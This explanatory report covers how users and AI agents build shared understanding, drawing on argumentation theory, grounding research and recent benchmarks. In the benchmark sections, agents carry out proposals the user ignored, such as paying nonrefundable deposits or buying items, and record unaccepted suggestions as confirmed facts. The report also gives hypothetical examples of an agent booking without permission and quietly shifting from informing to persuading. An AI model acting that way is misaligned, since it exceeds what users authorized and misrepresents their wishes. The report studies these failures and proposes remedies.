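# How People and AI Agents Reach Shared Understanding Through Dialogue

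## What these exchanges are for

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions for a person, the user. Agents book travel, answer mail, edit files and buy things. Their instructions are usually short, so they fill in the missing details from what they believe about the user. Those beliefs can be wrong, and so can the reasons an agent gives for what it did. Dialogue lets the user and the agent find such mistakes by questioning and disputing each other's premises. The study of how this works draws on much older ideas, including Aristotle's classification of arguments, the modern logic of debate, the psychology of conversation, and theorems on when two reasoners who keep exchanging opinions must end up agreeing.

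### The 06:10 train

A user has a meeting at 10:00 in another city and asks an agent to arrange the journey. One option leaves at 06:10 and arrives at 08:00, and another leaves at 07:40 and arrives at 09:30. The agent books the 06:10 and says, "You like to arrive early, and the 07:40 is often late."

The claim that the user likes to arrive early is an assumption, because the agent reasons as if it were true without having confirmed it. The claim that the 07:40 is often late is about the world, and can be checked against the railway's records regardless of what the user likes. Even together, the two claims do not justify choosing the 06:10, because a person who likes to arrive early may like sleep more. The agent has left out a rule, such as "if the traveler likes to arrive early and the later train is often late, take the earlier one".

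Logicians call an argument with a missing piece an enthymeme. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (Feng and Hunter, 2026) gives a simpler example, in which r stands for "the weather report predicts rain" and u for "take an umbrella". u does not follow from r alone ({r} ⊬ u), but it does once the conditional r → u is added ({r, r → u} ⊢ u). For the train, let a be the assumption about arriving early, w the claim about the 07:40, and b the conclusion that the 06:10 is the one to book. Then {a, w} ⊬ b, but {a, w, (a ∧ w) → b} ⊢ b.

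This repair is easy because a conditional of the form "if these premises are true, so is this conclusion" closes the gap between any premises and any conclusion, however silly. Writing the conditional down therefore shows the user where to look but leaves open whether to accept it. Feng and Hunter prompt a large language model (a program trained on text to produce text, of the kind most current agents run on) for two chains of steps from the same premise, one ending in the claim and the other in something neutral or contrary to it.

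Breitholtz (2020), in *Enthymemes and Topoi in Dialogue*, uses Aristotle's word topos for the general principle behind such an argument, and observes that people can recognize a topos without agreeing with it. "Give the porter a coin, he carried the bags" relies on the principle that work deserves a reward. An equally familiar principle, that porters already earn a wage for carrying bags, leads to the opposite conclusion. In the train example, "leave a margin" supports taking the 06:10, while the equally familiar "sleep well before an important meeting" counts against it. Breitholtz also reports the linguist Oswald Ducrot's view that such principles hold by degrees. For example, the warmer the day, the better the reason to go to the beach. "Often late" could mean one morning in three or one in twenty, and the lower figure makes the case for the 06:10 much weaker.

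Neither the user nor the agent can see what the other is reasoning from. The agent relies on traces such as calendar entries, old bookings and messages to build a user model, which is its set of beliefs about the user's knowledge, wants and situation. Suppose it inferred that the user likes to arrive early from four trips on which the user turned up an hour ahead. The user may remember that there was no later train on any of those trips. The user, in turn, cannot see which punctuality figures the agent consulted, or whether it consulted any. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) describes a shopping agent that buys a part that looks overpriced. The agent knows that the cheaper model is incompatible with what the user needs, but it has failed to take the user's budget into account. In another example, an agent mistakes a business trip for a holiday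 and books scenic flights with several layovers and a resort far from the meeting. Each booking makes sense for a holiday, so the agent would not find the mistake by checking the bookings against its own beliefs.

Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that people and agents working together can generally observe each other's beliefs, goals and intentions only in part. They add that an agent may give a plausible account of what someone intends but fail to keep it consistent or revise it properly when new evidence arrives.

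Either the user or the agent can start a discussion of the premises. The agent can check its assumptions, for instance by asking whether the user wants to arrive well before ten before it books. In the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company also expects agents to fill in the details of a loose instruction themselves while controlling side effects in the world. An agent that asked about everything would not meet this expectation. Agents can also check assumptions without asking questions. Bansal and colleagues suggest showing users the preferences that an agent has inferred, and point to the list of remembered facts that ChatGPT displays and lets its users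 delete.

The user, in turn, can challenge the agent's reasons. They can question or attack a premise, the rule or the conclusion, and the agent is then expected to defend or revise its reasoning. Mirsky and colleagues want users to be able to find what an agent has assumed, dispute its premises and see how an objection affects the result. In practice, checking and challenging can overlap. A user who says "I was only early because there was no later train" is challenging the agent's reasoning and also supplying information that the agent failed to check.

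### Four outcomes

An exchange about the 06:10 train can produce any of four results. Each can occur without the other three, and people can easily measure one but report another. The user *understands* the decision if they can say which premises and rule support it and what would have changed it. The user *agrees* if they accept it as the thing to do. The decision is *correct* if it serves what the user really wants, given how the trains actually run. The agent has *permission* if someone entitled to approve the booking did so beforehand.

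A user can understand an agent's decision even when the decision is mistaken, unwanted and unauthorized. Suppose the agent fully explains why it bought a ticket for a train earlier than the 07:40, and the user can repeat the argument and say how punctual the 07:40 would have to be to change the choice. The user understands the decision, but the agent read the figures for the wrong line, the 07:40 is nearly always on time, the user would rather have slept, and the agent had a standing instruction not to buy tickets without asking.

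Or the user glances at the booking and agrees to it, assuming the early train is cheaper. The agent never said this, and it is false. The 07:40 is cheaper, and it is punctual too. The ticket is also charged to the employer's account, where only the travel office can approve purchases, and nobody asked the travel office.

An agent's decision can be correct even if the user neither understands it nor authorized it. Suppose an agent chooses the 06:10 train because the 07:40 arrives after ten on one morning in three, and this user would indeed lose the sleep to avoid that. The user sees only a calendar entry for the 06:10, which looks absurd, and objects. The agent also had no authority to buy the ticket.

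Permission needs less discussion than the other purposes of these exchanges. Suppose a user tells an agent, "Book whatever you think best, I don't want to hear about it." The agent misreads the figures and books a ticket for the 06:10. The user later finds the ticket, can't see the point of it and is annoyed. The agent made a mistake, but it had permission to book the ticket.

Some designers of dialogue systems build part of this separation into the moves speakers can make. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) gives medical experts one request for when they know that something is the case but do not see why, and another for when they do not agree that it is the case. "Why is the 07:40 late so often?" is a request of the first kind, while "Is it really?" asks for a justification. The paper also describes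 an earlier system that keeps an "understanding store", a list of the links the user is still missing. The explanation has succeeded once the list is empty, even if the user still dislikes the decision.

The distinction between agreement and correctness is more contentious. The Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin, whose book *Fallacies* (1970) founded the formal study of dialogue, compared three standards for the premises of a good argument: that they are true, that the arguer knows them to be true, or that the parties accept them. According to course notes from McMaster University, Hamblin held that in practice an argument from accepted premises by accepted steps is good even if a premise is false, and he regarded truth as an onlooker's concept. The notes also record the objection that acceptance alone is too weak a standard and that rational acceptability might serve better. This objection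 has force where an agent acts in the world, because whether the 07:40 runs late does not depend on what the two parties have accepted about it. Breitholtz also remarks that a speaker can build a convincing argument from false beliefs as well as from true ones.

Mirsky and colleagues note that a user may permit an agent to gather information but still expect to control important decisions. In their example, a personal assistant may move a routine appointment without asking but may not cancel an important meeting. The assistant would need permission to cancel even if it had excellent reasons for doing so.

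### Types of dialogue

Which of these results an exchange should produce depends on its type. *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity* (Walton and Macagno, 2007) reproduces the standard classification, which Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe published in 1995. It sorts dialogues by their starting situation and the participants' shared goal, which may differ from what each privately wants. Besides the five types below, it includes eristic dialogue, or quarreling.

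| Type | Starting situation | Shared goal | With the train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | One party lacks information | Spreading knowledge | The user asks how often the 07:40 is late |
| Inquiry | General ignorance | Growth of knowledge and agreement | Both work out whether the 07:40 would get the user there by ten |
| Persuasion | Conflicting points of view | Resolving the conflict by argument | The agent defends the 06:10, the user the 07:40 |
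| Deliberation | Need for action | A decision | Both weigh the two trains and choose |
| Negotiation | Conflicting interests and a need to cooperate | A deal | The user and a colleague who wants to share a taxi at eight settle on a train |

The type of dialogue determines what counts as success. Information-seeking succeeds when the user has the figure, even if the user then takes the other train. Walton and Macagno hold that an inquiry succeeds only when all participants agree on the same conclusion, and that they generally may not take back what they have granted along the way. A persuasion dialogue succeeds when argument has resolved the difference. A deliberation can end without general agreement, because someone with authority may decide. If the user hears the agent out, remains unconvinced about the delays and says "book the 07:40", the exchange has succeeded as deliberation even though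 it failed as persuasion. In a negotiation the parties concede goods or services, so a colleague who accepts the later train in return for a free taxi has not admitted that the train is punctual.

Designers of AI debates commonly fix the number of rounds in advance, and Mirsky and colleagues use these distinctions to argue against that practice. Parties who are unsure of a fact should inquire into it, those with rival proposals should deliberate, and those whose interests clash may have to negotiate. Counting rounds doesn't show whether any of these exchanges has achieved its purpose. Shaheen and colleagues instead let the participants close the discussion by consent. In their example of three doctors, two are ready to stop, but the third refuses because nobody has answered a proposal to run one more blood test. The others respond, one in favor and one against, and the third doctor then lets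 the discussion close without getting the test. Shaheen and colleagues class the exchange as inquiry, although it produces a recommendation about what to do, which sounds at least as much like deliberation. The types are models for judging conversations, and real conversations mix them.

Conversations also shift from one type to another, sometimes usefully. Walton and Macagno give the example of a contractor who wants to lay shallow foundations and argues that the owner should agree because the owner already got the steel girders. The owner declines to trade and asks what the safety standards are. This shift to information-seeking helps the negotiation get past a deadlock. Other shifts serve only one side. If the user asks how often the 07:40 is late and the agent argues for taking the 06:10 instead, the agent has moved from informing to persuading, and the user may not notice.

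### Hamblin's dialogue games

Hamblin treated a dialogue as a game, with rules for which moves a player may make, when, and with what effect. Computer scientists now call these rules a dialogue protocol. Each player has a commitment store, a public record of what that player has asserted or conceded. *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System* (Walton, 2011) describes one of Hamblin's games, the very simple Why-Because System with Questions. Two players take turns, and they may assert a statement, retract one, ask whether a statement is true, ask "Why A?", or demand that the other player resolve a contradiction. Hamblin defines a player's commitments as what the player states, what the player agrees to when the other states it, and whatever clearly follows from either.

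A player asked "Why A?" may assert A again, withdraw A, or offer some statement B together with the conditional B → A. In the train example, the agent asserts b, that the 06:10 is the one to book, and b enters its store. The user asks why. If the agent gives a supporting argument, it must state both a ∧ w and (a ∧ w) → b, so the user can now question the rule it had left unspoken. If the user then asks "Why a?" and the agent has only four old trips as evidence, it can withdraw a. The conclusion b stays in its store, but without the support the agent had offered for it.

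The game lets a player answer "Why A?" by asserting A again, so an agent could meet every question about the 07:40 by repeating that it is often late. Walton points out that this falls short of an ordinary burden of proof, and cites a later rule by Walton and Krabbe that requires a challenged player to offer at least one argument at the next move. Hamblin also considered requiring both players to be already committed to every supporting premise, but judged the rule unnecessarily strong. It would prevent the agent from introducing a punctuality figure until the user had accepted it.

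A commitment need not be a belief, so a user can hold an AI agent to its statements without first deciding whether it believes anything, or whether the reason it states is the one that produced the booking. But somebody has to turn ordinary sentences into entries in the commitment store, and Mirsky and colleagues warn that the guarantees of a formal system depend on how accurately and completely this is done. For example, the notation that Feng and Hunter use as a step between English and logic has no verb tenses, so it represents "the train was late" and "the train will be late" in the same way.

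Silence is a harder case. If a user reads "you like to arrive early, and the 07:40 is often late" and replies only to the first half, they have neither agreed to the second half nor rejected it. Hamblin's definition counts only agreement. Whether the agent may treat the delays as agreed depends on how people ordinarily show that they have understood and accepted what someone said, which psychologists study as grounding.

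## Common ground and how it is established

Common ground is what the user and agent both take to be shared between them for the purpose of the conversation. Whether the user's silence about the 07:40's delays settles the point depends on what the common ground includes.

The usual account of common ground comes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker (1978), whom Clark and Schaefer quote in *Contributing to Discourse* (1989). A speaker presupposes whatever he takes for granted as background to the conversation, and common ground is what he assumes everyone in it presupposes. Each person therefore relies on their own estimate of what is shared, and these estimates can differ without anyone noticing. In Stalnaker's account, an assertion expands common ground by adding its content to what the participants presuppose, unless someone rejects it.

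The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that common ground can grow without anyone asserting the new information. If a remark presupposes something that isn't yet shared, people usually begin to take it for granted, a process Lewis called accommodation. Someone who hears "Even Connie has read *Ulysses*" and doesn't object also accepts that other people have read the book and that nobody expected Connie to. Similarly, if an agent says, "Since you like to arrive early, I booked the 06:10," and the user replies by asking what the ticket cost, the user's preference for arriving early becomes common ground.

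Under Stalnaker's rule, the user who said nothing about the delays has let them into the common ground, but under Hamblin's definition of a commitment they are still just the agent's claim. Clark and Schaefer, psychologists at Stanford University, thought that Stalnaker's rule left out a step, since a hearer can only reject what he has understood. Suppose Ann says "She's leaving" and means that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may not hear her, or he may hear "She's sleeping", or think that Ann means Diane or that Connie is leaving her husband. Bob rejects nothing in any of these cases, yet he and Ann now have different beliefs about what they share, and whatever they say next may increase the difference. *Dialogue is the Plan* (İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) describes the same failure between two AI agents. One writes "Schedule it for 2 PM" and the other answers "Confirmed", but both have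 wrongly presumed that they are in the same time zone.

### Presentation and acceptance

Clark and Schaefer proposed that people add to their common ground jointly, through a process called grounding, which has two phases. In the presentation phase, speaker A presents an utterance for listener B to consider, and assumes that if B gives strong enough evidence, A can believe that B has understood. In the acceptance phase, B gives evidence that he believes he understands, and assumes that once A registers this evidence, A will also believe that B understands.

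One of their examples comes from recordings of everyday British conversation. A asks how much time Norman gets off. B says "pardon", A repeats the question, and B says "oh, only Friday and Monday". A answers "m" and B carries on. A utters the question twice but succeeds in asking it only the second time. B's "oh" shows A that B thinks he has understood, and the answer lets A check. Had B replied "about six hundred pounds a month", A would have known that B thought the question was about pay. A accepts the answer, and only then can both conclude that B understood the question.

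People never understand each other perfectly, so they need a point at which to stop checking. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, place that point where the speaker and the partners mutually believe that the partners have understood what the speaker meant "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". The criterion therefore depends on the purpose. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan describes two people arranging to meet. If one of them really hates being stood up in public, he will want strong evidence that the other has understood the arrangement. Similarly, a reply of "OK" may be enough when an agent suggests a café but not when it proposes a nonrefundable ticket.

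"Acceptance" here means accepting that one has understood an utterance, not agreeing with it. *Redundancy in Collaborative Dialogue* (Walker, 1992) distinguishes the two using calls to a radio show about personal finance. In one call, the host tells Ruth to put $15,000 into a two-and-a-half-year certificate. She asks whether he means the full 15, he says that he does, and she answers, "Gee. Not at my age." Ruth rejects the advice after confirming that she has understood it.

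Walker also gives a reason for treating silence as evidence of acceptance. In her model, people who detect a conflict with their own beliefs are supposed to show it as soon as possible. If they generally do, a speaker who hears no objection may infer acceptance where the purpose of the conversation requires it. This inference is only a default, and stronger evidence can overturn it later. The agent in the train example may therefore proceed for now as if the user accepts the claim about delays, but it cannot later hold the user to that claim in the way it could if the user had said "yes".

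### The strength of evidence

Clark and Schaefer ranked five kinds of evidence of understanding that a listener can give. The list below gives their ranking from strongest to weakest, as reproduced in Traum's *On Clark and Schaefer's Contribution Model and its applicability to Human-Computer Collaboration*. In the examples, the agent has just said, "Your train is the 06:10 from North Station."

| Evidence | What the listener does | What the user might do |
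|---|---|---|
| Display | Repeats all or part of the utterance word for word | "06:10, North Station" |
| Demonstration | Shows what he or she took it to mean | "Then I need a taxi at half past five" |
| Acknowledgment | Nods or says "uh huh", "yeah" or the like | "OK" |
| Next relevant contribution | Starts on whatever would sensibly come next | "Can I get breakfast on board?" |
| Continued attention | Goes on attending without signs of trouble | Keeps reading |

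Traum, a computer scientist who builds dialogue systems, doubts that repetition should rank above demonstration. A listener can repeat words without understanding them, so a demonstration is usually better evidence. Walker's analysis supports this view. She argues that the belief that someone has understood rests on several assumptions, including that they were paying attention, that they heard the words, and that they took the words in the intended sense. A repetition supports only the first two of these, while a paraphrase supports all three. Walker also assumes that a belief is only as strong as its weakest assumption, so after a repetition the speaker is still guessing whether the listener understood the intended meaning.

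Traum sees a bigger problem with the fourth kind. A user who never read the agent's message could just as sensibly ask about breakfast, so the agent cannot tell whether the user accepted the message or missed it. This matters because users of chat systems often move straight to their next request.

Traum adds that Clark and Schaefer's model works better for analyzing a finished conversation than for deciding what to say during one. For example, a speaker might say "Move the boxcar to Corning" and then "and load it with oranges". Clark and Schaefer count this as one presentation if the listener says "ok" only at the end, but as two if the listener says "ok" after each half. After the first half, neither party can know whether it will count as a whole presentation or as part of one. Traum's own system therefore tracked the effect of each utterance as it came.

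### Repair

A listener who mishears or doesn't understand a speaker can ask for a repair, and the form of the request shows how much the listener heard and understood. Clark and Brennan distinguish four states: the listener did not notice that anyone spoke, noticed but did not hear the words correctly, heard them but did not understand, or understood. In one of their recordings, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she says "no". By repeating only the end of the question, Barbara shows Alan that she caught the beginning and needs help only with the end.

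Speakers prefer to notice and correct their own problems rather than have others do it. Clark and Brennan explain both preferences by the principle of least collaborative effort, which says that people in a conversation try to minimize their combined work from the start of a contribution to its acceptance. A correction by the listener usually takes extra turns. The same principle explains why people do not plan perfect sentences. One speaker, trying to identify an abstract figure for a partner, called it "the person ice skating that has two arms?" with a rising tone, which invited the partner to object if the description was not good enough. This took less joint effort than working out a flawless description alone.

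İnan and colleagues conclude that, with AI agents, vagueness is efficient as long as misunderstandings are easy to repair. A user who types "get me there for ten" is relying on being able to correct the agent. That instruction would be reasonable with a travel clerk who checks before booking, but it is risky with an agent that immediately buys a nonrefundable ticket, because a mistake is then expensive to repair.

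### The regress of acknowledgments

An acknowledgment is an utterance that the other party might miss. If A needs evidence that B understood, B seems to need evidence that A received that evidence, and so on forever. The coordinated attack problem, which Jim Gray introduced in 1978, is a precise version of this worry from computer science. Two generals want to attack a common enemy but will attack only together, and they can communicate only through messengers, who may never arrive.

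General A sends a messenger to General B to propose an attack at dawn. If the messenger arrives, B knows the plan, but A does not know that B knows, so A will not attack. B sends a reply. If it arrives, A knows that B knows, but B cannot be sure that A received it. If A then confirms the reply, A cannot be sure that the confirmation arrived. Let Eφ mean "everyone in the group knows φ". Then φ is common knowledge when Eφ, EEφ, EEEφ and so on all hold. Each message that arrives adds only one layer of knowledge, so no finite number of messages can make the plan common knowledge.

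Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, proved that the generals need all the layers. A correct plan lets them attack only if the attack itself is common knowledge between them at that moment. Halpern and Moses also proved that when delivery is not guaranteed, messages cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have been common knowledge without them. *Common knowledge revisited* shows that, as a result, neither general ever attacks under a correct plan. According to *A computer scientist looks at game theory*, even the arrival of a single message cannot become common knowledge.

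To see why, suppose that some plan makes both generals attack, and let n be the smallest number of delivered messages after which they do. Whoever sent the nth message cannot tell whether it arrived. If that message and any later ones were lost, the sender would see exactly the same things and would still attack. Since the plan never lets one general attack alone, the other must also attack, after only n − 1 deliveries, which contradicts the choice of n. This rules out every n except 0, which would mean attacking without any messages, and the generals have no plan to attack before they communicate.

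Clark and Brennan say that the regress, in which every acceptance must itself be accepted, stops because some kinds of evidence need no separate reply. In one of their recordings, A reads out the start of a book number, "F six two", B repeats it, A says "yes", and B says "thanks very much". B's thanks accept the "yes" and also begin the next piece of business. Clark and Schaefer add that each acceptance needs weaker evidence than the one before. Traum objects that if the required evidence keeps shrinking, it eventually reaches zero, and the model does not distinguish needing very little evidence from needing none. He suggests that some utterances, such as plain acknowledgments, do not need to be acknowledged.

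This is consistent with the theorem because Clark and his coauthors require less certainty than the generals, who accept no chance of attacking alone. If each messenger arrives 99 times in 100, and B attacks on receiving the order and A on receiving B's reply, then B attacks alone slightly less than once in 100 tries (0.99 × 0.01). Requiring one more reply before B attacks hardly changes the figure (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.01) and shifts the risk to A. Sending three independent messengers with each message works much better, because all three get lost only once in a million times. Under the standard "sufficient for current purposes", people who can accept a risk of that size can stop there.

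The criterion still requires the parties to believe *mutually* that they have understood each other. To avoid replacing the endless list of what each party knows with an equally endless list of what each believes, Walker adopts Lewis's definition of mutual belief. A group mutually believes something if there is a situation that meets three conditions: (1) everyone has reason to believe that the situation holds, (2) the situation indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe this, and (3) it indicates the thing in question to everyone. Two people looking at the same timetable on the table between them meet all three conditions. The generals fail the second because the sender does not see the messenger arrive. A chat window falls between these cases. Both parties can usually see the same transcript, but its presence doesn't show that the user has read it.

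Clark's criterion deals with the regress when the parties share a situation or can tolerate a small risk of misunderstanding, which covers most conversation. It does not work for actions where even a small risk is intolerable. Many dealings with agents are easier than the generals' problem because only one party acts. An agent buying a ticket has to know that the user said yes, but the user needs to know that the agent understood only if the user will do something that depends on it, such as leaving for the station.

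### Language models in conversation

Early studies found that language models skip much of this work. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) showed that models produced fewer grounding acts than people did and tended to presume common ground instead of building it, according to *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In 2025, Shaikh and other colleagues analyzed logs from real use. They found that models started grounding far less often than people and that early failures to ground predicted trouble later in the conversation, according to *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026).

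Researchers have since tested models in games designed to require pairs to build common ground. *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (Imai, İnan and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which each player sees three photographs and the two must find out by talking which ones they share. Over three rounds, human pairs scored 16.6 out of 18 on average, using 338 words over 74 turns. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 15.0, using 800 words over about 15 turns. But a pair can score well without establishing much common ground. GPT-4.1 tended to copy its partner's guesses, which raised its score whenever the right answers for both players happened to be the same.

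Zeng and colleagues adapted a classic experiment from the 1980s. A director sees twelve pictures of baskets in a certain order and describes them to a matcher, who has to pick out the same baskets from a set of sixteen and put them in that order. The baskets have no obvious names. The pair plays four rounds with the same baskets in a new order each time, and both can type as much as they like. The researchers tested 89 pairs: 32 of two people, 18 of two copies of GPT-5.2, and 39 of a person and GPT-5.2.

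Human pairs placed about 80% of the baskets correctly in the first round and over 90% in the fourth, while using fewer and fewer words. They settled on nicknames such as "scary rodent", which psychologists call conceptual pacts, meaning temporary agreements between two partners about how to refer to something. Accuracy for pairs of models fell from 92% to 77%. They used about three times as many words as people in the first round and did not use fewer in later rounds. Accuracy fell most when a model directed and a person matched, starting at 85% and dropping about 15 percentage points per round. When a person directed and a model matched, accuracy started lower than in any other pairing and stayed flat.

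The model matchers illustrate Traum's doubt about repetition. They usually accepted a description by repeating it in full, the strongest evidence of understanding in Clark and Schaefer's ranking, but sometimes still picked the wrong basket. Not all errors were failures of grounding, because in later rounds the model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, which would lead any matcher to choose wrongly.

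Zeng and colleagues had also turned the model's reasoning off so that it would answer quickly. When they turned it on for pairs of models, accuracy in the fourth round was 92% at low and medium effort and 100% at high effort. They still saw no sign of common ground, because accuracy did not rise steadily. But the pairs had little room to improve, since they began with eleven or twelve of the twelve baskets right, and each condition had at most two runs. The pairs also stayed wordy, which is better evidence that they lacked common ground, because a pair that has agreed on what to call a basket can stop describing it.

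Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 40 people solve puzzles with GPT-4.1. A helper who could see the target pattern told a worker which four pieces to choose from 24 and where to put them. In half of the games, the helper could also see the worker's progress, and the human-AI pairs solved significantly more puzzles in these games, as human pairs do in similar experiments. Unlike human pairs, they did not become more accurate over four puzzles, even though the same pieces recurred. They also made fewer clarifications and repairs when the helper could not see the worker's progress, whereas human pairs compensate by talking more.

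The transcripts suggest why. One person working under the model's instructions asked, "is that right?" The model replied that it could not see the board and went on to the next step, so this attempt at repair failed. Another person told the model to rotate a piece by 90 degrees. This repair worked, but the person had to repeat it when the same piece came up in the next puzzle.

*Frame of Reference* (Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can use what was established earlier in a conversation. Its benchmark, IndiRef, has 400 questions about recorded dialogues between two people. The questions refer to things indirectly, as people do, for example by asking for the color of the sofa in the room in front of the bathroom when several rooms have sofas. Some questions depend on what a remark implies. If one person asks whether their partner sees a pink towel in the bathroom,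 the partner can infer that the person asking has been in a bathroom with one. In a validation study, people answered 87.5% of questions correctly.

The models, all open and with 2 to 32 billion parameters, did much worse even when given the whole dialogue. In one of the two sets of dialogues, the best scores were 56% on questions about location and 40% on questions about implied information, as graded by another language model. Compressing the dialogue usually lowered scores. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, fell from 38% to 26% on the location questions when given only a summary, and to 6% in one test where a search system selected passages.

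None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best systems can do now. The failure to retain a repair is still relevant, because agents increasingly work across many sessions and rely on notes about earlier ones.

### Proposals the user never accepted

Chen and colleagues studied whether an agent that stores a conversation and acts on it months later can still tell what was proposed from what was agreed. They reviewed 34 existing benchmarks and found none that tested this. Most checked whether a system remembered what the user had said or wanted.

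In one scenario, a user mentions an invitation from Marta, a friend from painting class. The assistant accepts it and adds that from now on it will say yes to invitations whenever the calendar is free. In one version, the user replies, "Perfect, make that the default going forward." In another, the user instead asks how to get grass stains out of jeans. Months later a colleague, Kevin, invites the user to birthday drinks on a free evening. The assistant should accept in the first version and ask the user in the second.

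The benchmark has 160 such scenarios: 80 about preferences, 40 about tasks the assistant offers to take over, and 40 about ways of doing things. Each comes in five versions, for a total of 800 test instances. In four versions, the user accepts the proposal, ignores it, accepts it but later revises it, or accepts it within limits (for example, only for friends from painting class). In the fifth, the assistant never makes the proposal. The versions are otherwise the same, and each history covers 18 sessions over two to five months. When human raters judged what the agent should do, they agreed with the benchmark's answers 88% of the time. Most disagreements were about whether an agent may go ahead if it states its assumptions.

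The scoring works on pairs. An agent that always acts would be right in every accepted case, and one that always asks would be right in every ignored case, though neither can tell them apart. Chen and colleagues therefore award a point only if the agent gets both members of a pair right. Let s be 1 for a correct action and 0 otherwise, and let there be N pairs. Then

Sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ s(accepted case) × s(ignored case)

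They measure contextual selectivity the same way, with one situation inside the limits the user set and one outside them. They also report the rate of false common ground, which is anything one party treats as settled although the other never accepted it. They measure this rate as the share of ignored proposals that the agent carries out anyway.

They tested four small, fast models (GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Flash), each with no memory, with the full history, and with each of four memory systems. The best sensitivity among the 24 combinations was 0.23, and the best selectivity was 0.43. An agent that chose between acting and asking by a fair coin flip would score about 0.25 on sensitivity. The models scored lower because they tended to do the same thing in both members of a pair. Remembering well did not help much. LangMem, a memory system that extracts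 facts and preferences from conversations, scored 0.75 with Qwen on an existing test of how well systems follow changing preferences, but only 0.23 on sensitivity.

More information could even do harm. Chen and colleagues added the content of the assistant's proposals to what the memory system Mem0 had stored, without saying whether the user had accepted them. Qwen's rate of false common ground rose from 0.26 to 0.53, and the rate rose in all eight combinations that they report in detail. In one case, three models had been asking before they booked a campsite with a $95 nonrefundable deposit. Once the old suggestion was in memory, they booked it without asking.

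The distinction between accepted and ignored proposals can be lost at three points. First, the memory system may not record it. In one scenario, the assistant suggested audiobooks read by their authors, and the user responded by asking when a passport would expire. LangMem recorded that the user "prefers author-narrated audiobooks", and all four models later bought one without asking. Second, the memory may contain the distinction, but the search may not find it. A-Mem stored enough to tell accepted from ignored proposals in 94% of pairs but retrieved enough in none, because a brief reply such as "sure" contains no words about the topic that a search could match. Third, a model may have the evidence and not use it. With the full history available, 71% of errors were of this kind.

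Chen and colleagues found the same problem in two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, running on Qwen and DeepSeek. When these agents kept in memory a suggestion of their own that the user had ignored, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user in 86% to 100% of cases. Lewis's accommodation has a similar effect within a single conversation, where the user can still object, but a user who never sees the agent's memory would not know there was anything to object to.

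### Recording what the user accepted

A simple remedy is to record whether the user accepted each proposal. When Chen and colleagues gave the models a perfect record of the proposals alone, sensitivity was 0.09 for Qwen and 0.07 for DeepSeek. Adding the user's response to each proposal raised it to 0.34 and 0.41, though Gemini's stayed near zero. Reasoning helped much only when the models had these responses. It raised DeepSeek's sensitivity from 0.43 to 0.73 with them, but from 0.04 to 0.07 without them. Recording the responses was less effective as an addition to existing memory systems. Qwen's false common ground was 0.26 with nothing added, 0.53 with Mem0, and 0.29 with both Mem0 and the responses.

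Their fuller remedy, the Grounding Layer, has three parts. A ledger lists each arrangement, who proposed it, whether and within what limits the user accepted it, and the dialogue that shows this. A gate checks the ledger before any action with consequences and makes the agent ask if the proposal is still pending. A final check goes back to the original conversation in case the ledger omits something. The ledger resembles Hamblin's commitment store and follows his definition in keeping a proposal pending when the user doesn't respond to it. İnan and colleagues likewise argue that any agent that works with others should keep what someone has mentioned separate in its memory from what both parties have established.

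The layer raised sensitivity in all ten combinations of model and memory that Chen and colleagues tried. The table shows four of them. "Unauthorized" is the share of cases in which the agent carried out a proposal that the user had ignored or limited to other situations.

| Model and memory | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Unauthorized before | Unauthorized after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
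| DeepSeek, full history | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Qwen, full history | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek, LangMem | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Qwen, LangMem | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.08 |

The ledger may not account for all of the improvement. In a comparison using the memory system MemOS, a control version had the same rules and the same access to the old conversation but no ledger. DeepSeek reached a sensitivity of 0.27 with the control and 0.44 with the full layer. For Qwen the figures were 0.36 and 0.41, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even with the full layer, the agents got about half or more of the pairs wrong. Larger models might do better with or without the layer, but Chen and colleagues did not test any.

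Real users are also less clear than the ones in the benchmark. Chen and colleagues studied 395 proposals made by assistants in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Users explicitly accepted 7% of the proposals without limits and did not respond to 24%. In the largest group, 41%, users went along with the proposal without saying yes, for example by taking the next step in the suggested activity. Clark and Schaefer would count that as good evidence of understanding, and Walker would let the assistant infer acceptance by default. It is much less certain that going along with a proposal also authorizes the assistant to do the same thing next month. In a smaller experiment, DeepSeek acted without asking in 43% of cases after an explicit yes, and in 31% after either this kind of implicit acceptance or no response. An agent that cannot tell how much a user has agreed to can always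 ask, but asking interrupts the user.

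## When an agent should check an assumption about its user

An agent should ask its user about an assumption when acting on it unchecked would, on average, cause more trouble than the interruption. To judge this, the agent has to estimate how likely the assumption is to be right, which depends on where the assumption came from.

### Where assumptions come from

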